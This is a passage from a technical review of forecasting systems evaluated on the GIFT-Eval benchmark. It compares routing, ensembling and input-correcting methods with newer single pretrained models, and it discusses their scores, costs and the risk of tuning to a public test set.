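*TW3Cast* (Thierry and Rochet, 2026) uses a table, fixed before forecasting starts, that assigns models to each of the 97 tasks, so every series in a task gets the same treatment. Thierry and Rochet built the table by testing the candidates on 100 to 600 windows from the end of each task's training data. It assigns one model to 16 tasks and an equal-weights average of two to four models to 54. The other 27 tasks use the winner of a contest among six pretrained models.

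Many of the models in the table are versions of Chronos-2, TiRex or Toto that Thierry and Rochet fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data, which took two to seven minutes per model on a GPU. A fine-tuned version entered the table only if it beat the contest's winner on the held-out windows. Because a model looks better on series it has already trained on, locally trained candidates had to win the contest by at least 12%.

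Over the 70 tasks with assigned models, TW3Cast uses an average of 2.2 models per series. It also makes some trial forecasts on each series' own history to catch cases where the assigned model fails badly. For the sales tasks, the table assigns the averaged forecasts of three models to daily restaurant visits, daily store sales and monthly car parts, and a single Chronos-2 model that was trained further to weekly store sales.

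On 14 September 2026, Thierry and Rochet ranked TW3Cast against 129 public entries on every task, and it came third with an average rank of 19.4. The best of its six pretrained models came 23rd on its own, with an average rank of 33.8. Running the contest on all 97 tasks gave an average rank of 38.0, worse than that single model's, so much of the success comes from the assigned models and averages. Even the top entry had an average rank of 14.9, so it was far from first on many tasks. Ranks can't be converted into MASE, so TW3Cast's result is hard to compare with TimeRouter's.

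Das and colleagues built a system, also called Synapse, that runs the whole pool and changes the weights at every time step. Each model's weight is proportional to the inverse of its recent error, measured over the whole range of outcomes it predicts. Three models with recent errors of 2, 4 and 4 get weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Synapse draws 1,500 random values from the models' predicted ranges in those proportions and takes their median as the forecast. It then treats this median as the actual value to update the errors and compute the weights for the next step.

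The procedure needs no training, but it favours models that agree with the majority. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is right when the others are wrong will lose weight. Their results on GIFT-Eval, with lower scores better, were:

| Method | Long horizon | Medium | Short | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2, the best single model overall | 0.789 | 0.759 | 0.695 | 0.728 |
| Sundial | 0.785 | 0.764 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
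| Median of all six | 0.793 | 0.767 | 0.707 | 0.762 |
| Synapse | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.700 | 0.719 |

Synapse beat the best single model by 1% overall and by 4% over long horizons, but was slightly worse over short ones. Three of the six models were weak, with scores between 0.875 and 0.946 (lower is better), which explains why the median did badly. With the same random draws but equal weights, the score was 0.738, so the changing weights improved it by about 2.6%. On the sales tasks, Synapse did no better than the plain median, scoring 0.690 against 0.688.

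The next table orders the systems roughly by how many models they run. The scores are the ones Ning and colleagues list. Their score for Synapse is lower than the one above, perhaps because the leaderboard entry uses newer models.

| System | How it chooses | Pretrained models run per series | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | One model for everything | 1 | 0.6978 |
| MoiraiAgent | A language model picks one | 1 or more | 0.6887 |
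| ZooCast | Matches embeddings | A few | 0.6920 |
| TW3Cast | Fixed table for each task | Mostly 1 to 4, plus trial forecasts | – |
| TSOrchestra | A language model combines several | Several | 0.6768 |
| TimeRouter | Classifiers and a gate | 4, twice each | 0.6765 |
| Synapse | New weights at every step | All (6 in the published test) | 0.6986 |

Running more models did not reliably improve the score. Synapse, which runs its whole pool, was less accurate than ZooCast, which runs a few.

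### Gaining accuracy with a poor chooser

Choosing the best option is hard for all of these systems. At 23.5% of time steps, Synapse gave its highest weight to the model that turned out best, compared with 16.7% for a random guess among six models. Its forecasts still improved, because the second or third best model is often nearly as good.

A system that corrects a model's input chooses even less well. Pandey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *GITCO* that one unusual stretch of history, such as a burst of volatility, can spoil a pretrained model's forecast. Their system divides 512 past values into 16 patches. A gate first decides whether to correct the history. If so, a router picks one of three small networks, each trained to find the most harmful patch in a different way. The system smooths that patch with a moving average over five values, and TimesFM 2.5 then forecasts as usual.

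The router picked the best of the three networks 33.3% of the time, the same rate as random guessing. Yet over 53 GIFT-Eval datasets, the gate and router together captured 89.9% of the gain an oracle would have made. Pandey and colleagues explain that the second-best network is often about as good as the best one, so a wrong choice usually loses little accuracy.

That explanation is incomplete. When Pandey and colleagues kept the gate but always used the same network, they got 43% of the full system's gain. If the three networks were interchangeable, a fixed choice would have done as well as the full system. The router must therefore have avoided some large mistakes, even though it picked the best network no more often than chance. Its 33.3% accuracy is also a rough estimate, because it comes from 53 datasets and varied widely between test folds.

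The gate matters because an unnecessary correction usually does harm. When the gate wrongly chose to intervene, the forecast got worse 83% of the time. The gate corrected 24 of the 53 datasets and improved 78% of those, but it missed many datasets where a correction would have brought a small gain. TimeRouter's gate is similar in that it also uses a safe default when a special choice looks risky.

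The overall gain was small. Pandey and colleagues report an average MASE reduction of 1.95%, but that figure seems to be an average absolute fall of 0.0195 in MASE. Their percentage gains add up to 57.3 over 53 datasets, an average of about 1.1%. The method also failed to transfer to Chronos-2, where corrections could have helped on 12 to 24 datasets but the same features couldn't predict which ones. A firm that changes its pretrained model would have to build and test a new gate.

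### Newer single models

By autumn 2026, several single models had beaten TimeRouter's score. *Timestral* lists the GIFT-Eval scores of leading pretrained models as of 15 October 2026. Its score for Chronos-2, 0.6978, matches the one Ning and colleagues report, so the two sets of scores are comparable.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 0.6575 |
| Timestral, 123 million | 0.6589 |
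| t0-gamma | 0.6608 |
| Falcon-2.0 | 0.6660 |
| Lingjiang2.0 | 0.6664 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.6668 |
| QiYao-M | 0.6711 |
| EXAONE-Forecast | 0.6733 |
| **TimeRouter** | **0.6765** |
| Timestral, 28 million | 0.6780 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.6978 |

The largest Timestral model has an error 2.8% below TimeRouter's and needs one forecast per series, while TimeRouter needs eight. The 28-million-parameter version is 0.2% worse than TimeRouter, but it forecasts 24 series a second on one core of an ordinary server processor, or 30,000 products in about 21 minutes. It needs no graphics processor, classifiers or training table. The gap between Chronos-2 and the largest Timestral model is 5.8%, almost twice what TimeRouter gained by routing.

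A router can also adopt new models. The firm first has to run each new model on the 155,000 training rows, but retraining TimeRouter's classifiers then takes about two minutes, even for a pool of 20 models. Nobody has published a score for TimeRouter with a pool of these newer models. In the September ranking by Thierry and Rochet, the top eight entries were all systems that route, combine or use agents. The top entry combined Synapse with a forecasting model that learns from a language model's reasoning. That ranking came before Timestral, but it suggests combining models still helps when the pool is up to date.

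A router has fewer chances to improve on a single model if that model is the most accurate on most kinds of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* compared seven pretrained models on versions of the benchmark's series altered to strengthen one property at a time, such as trend or intermittent demand. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate on at least five of the eight properties in every set of tests. The comparison did not include Timestral.

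The same paper warns that developers who reuse a fixed public test set tend to tune their systems to it. That warning applies to the single models as well as the routers. TimeRouter has an additional advantage on GIFT-Eval, because its training rows come from about 93 of the benchmark's 97 tasks. Its inputs include the horizon, the data frequency and the length of the series, so its classifiers could partly identify the dataset and choose a model that did well on it. Ning and colleagues report no results on other data. A router trained on GIFT-Eval would lose this advantage on a retailer's own catalogue, and might do no better there than the strongest model it chooses from.
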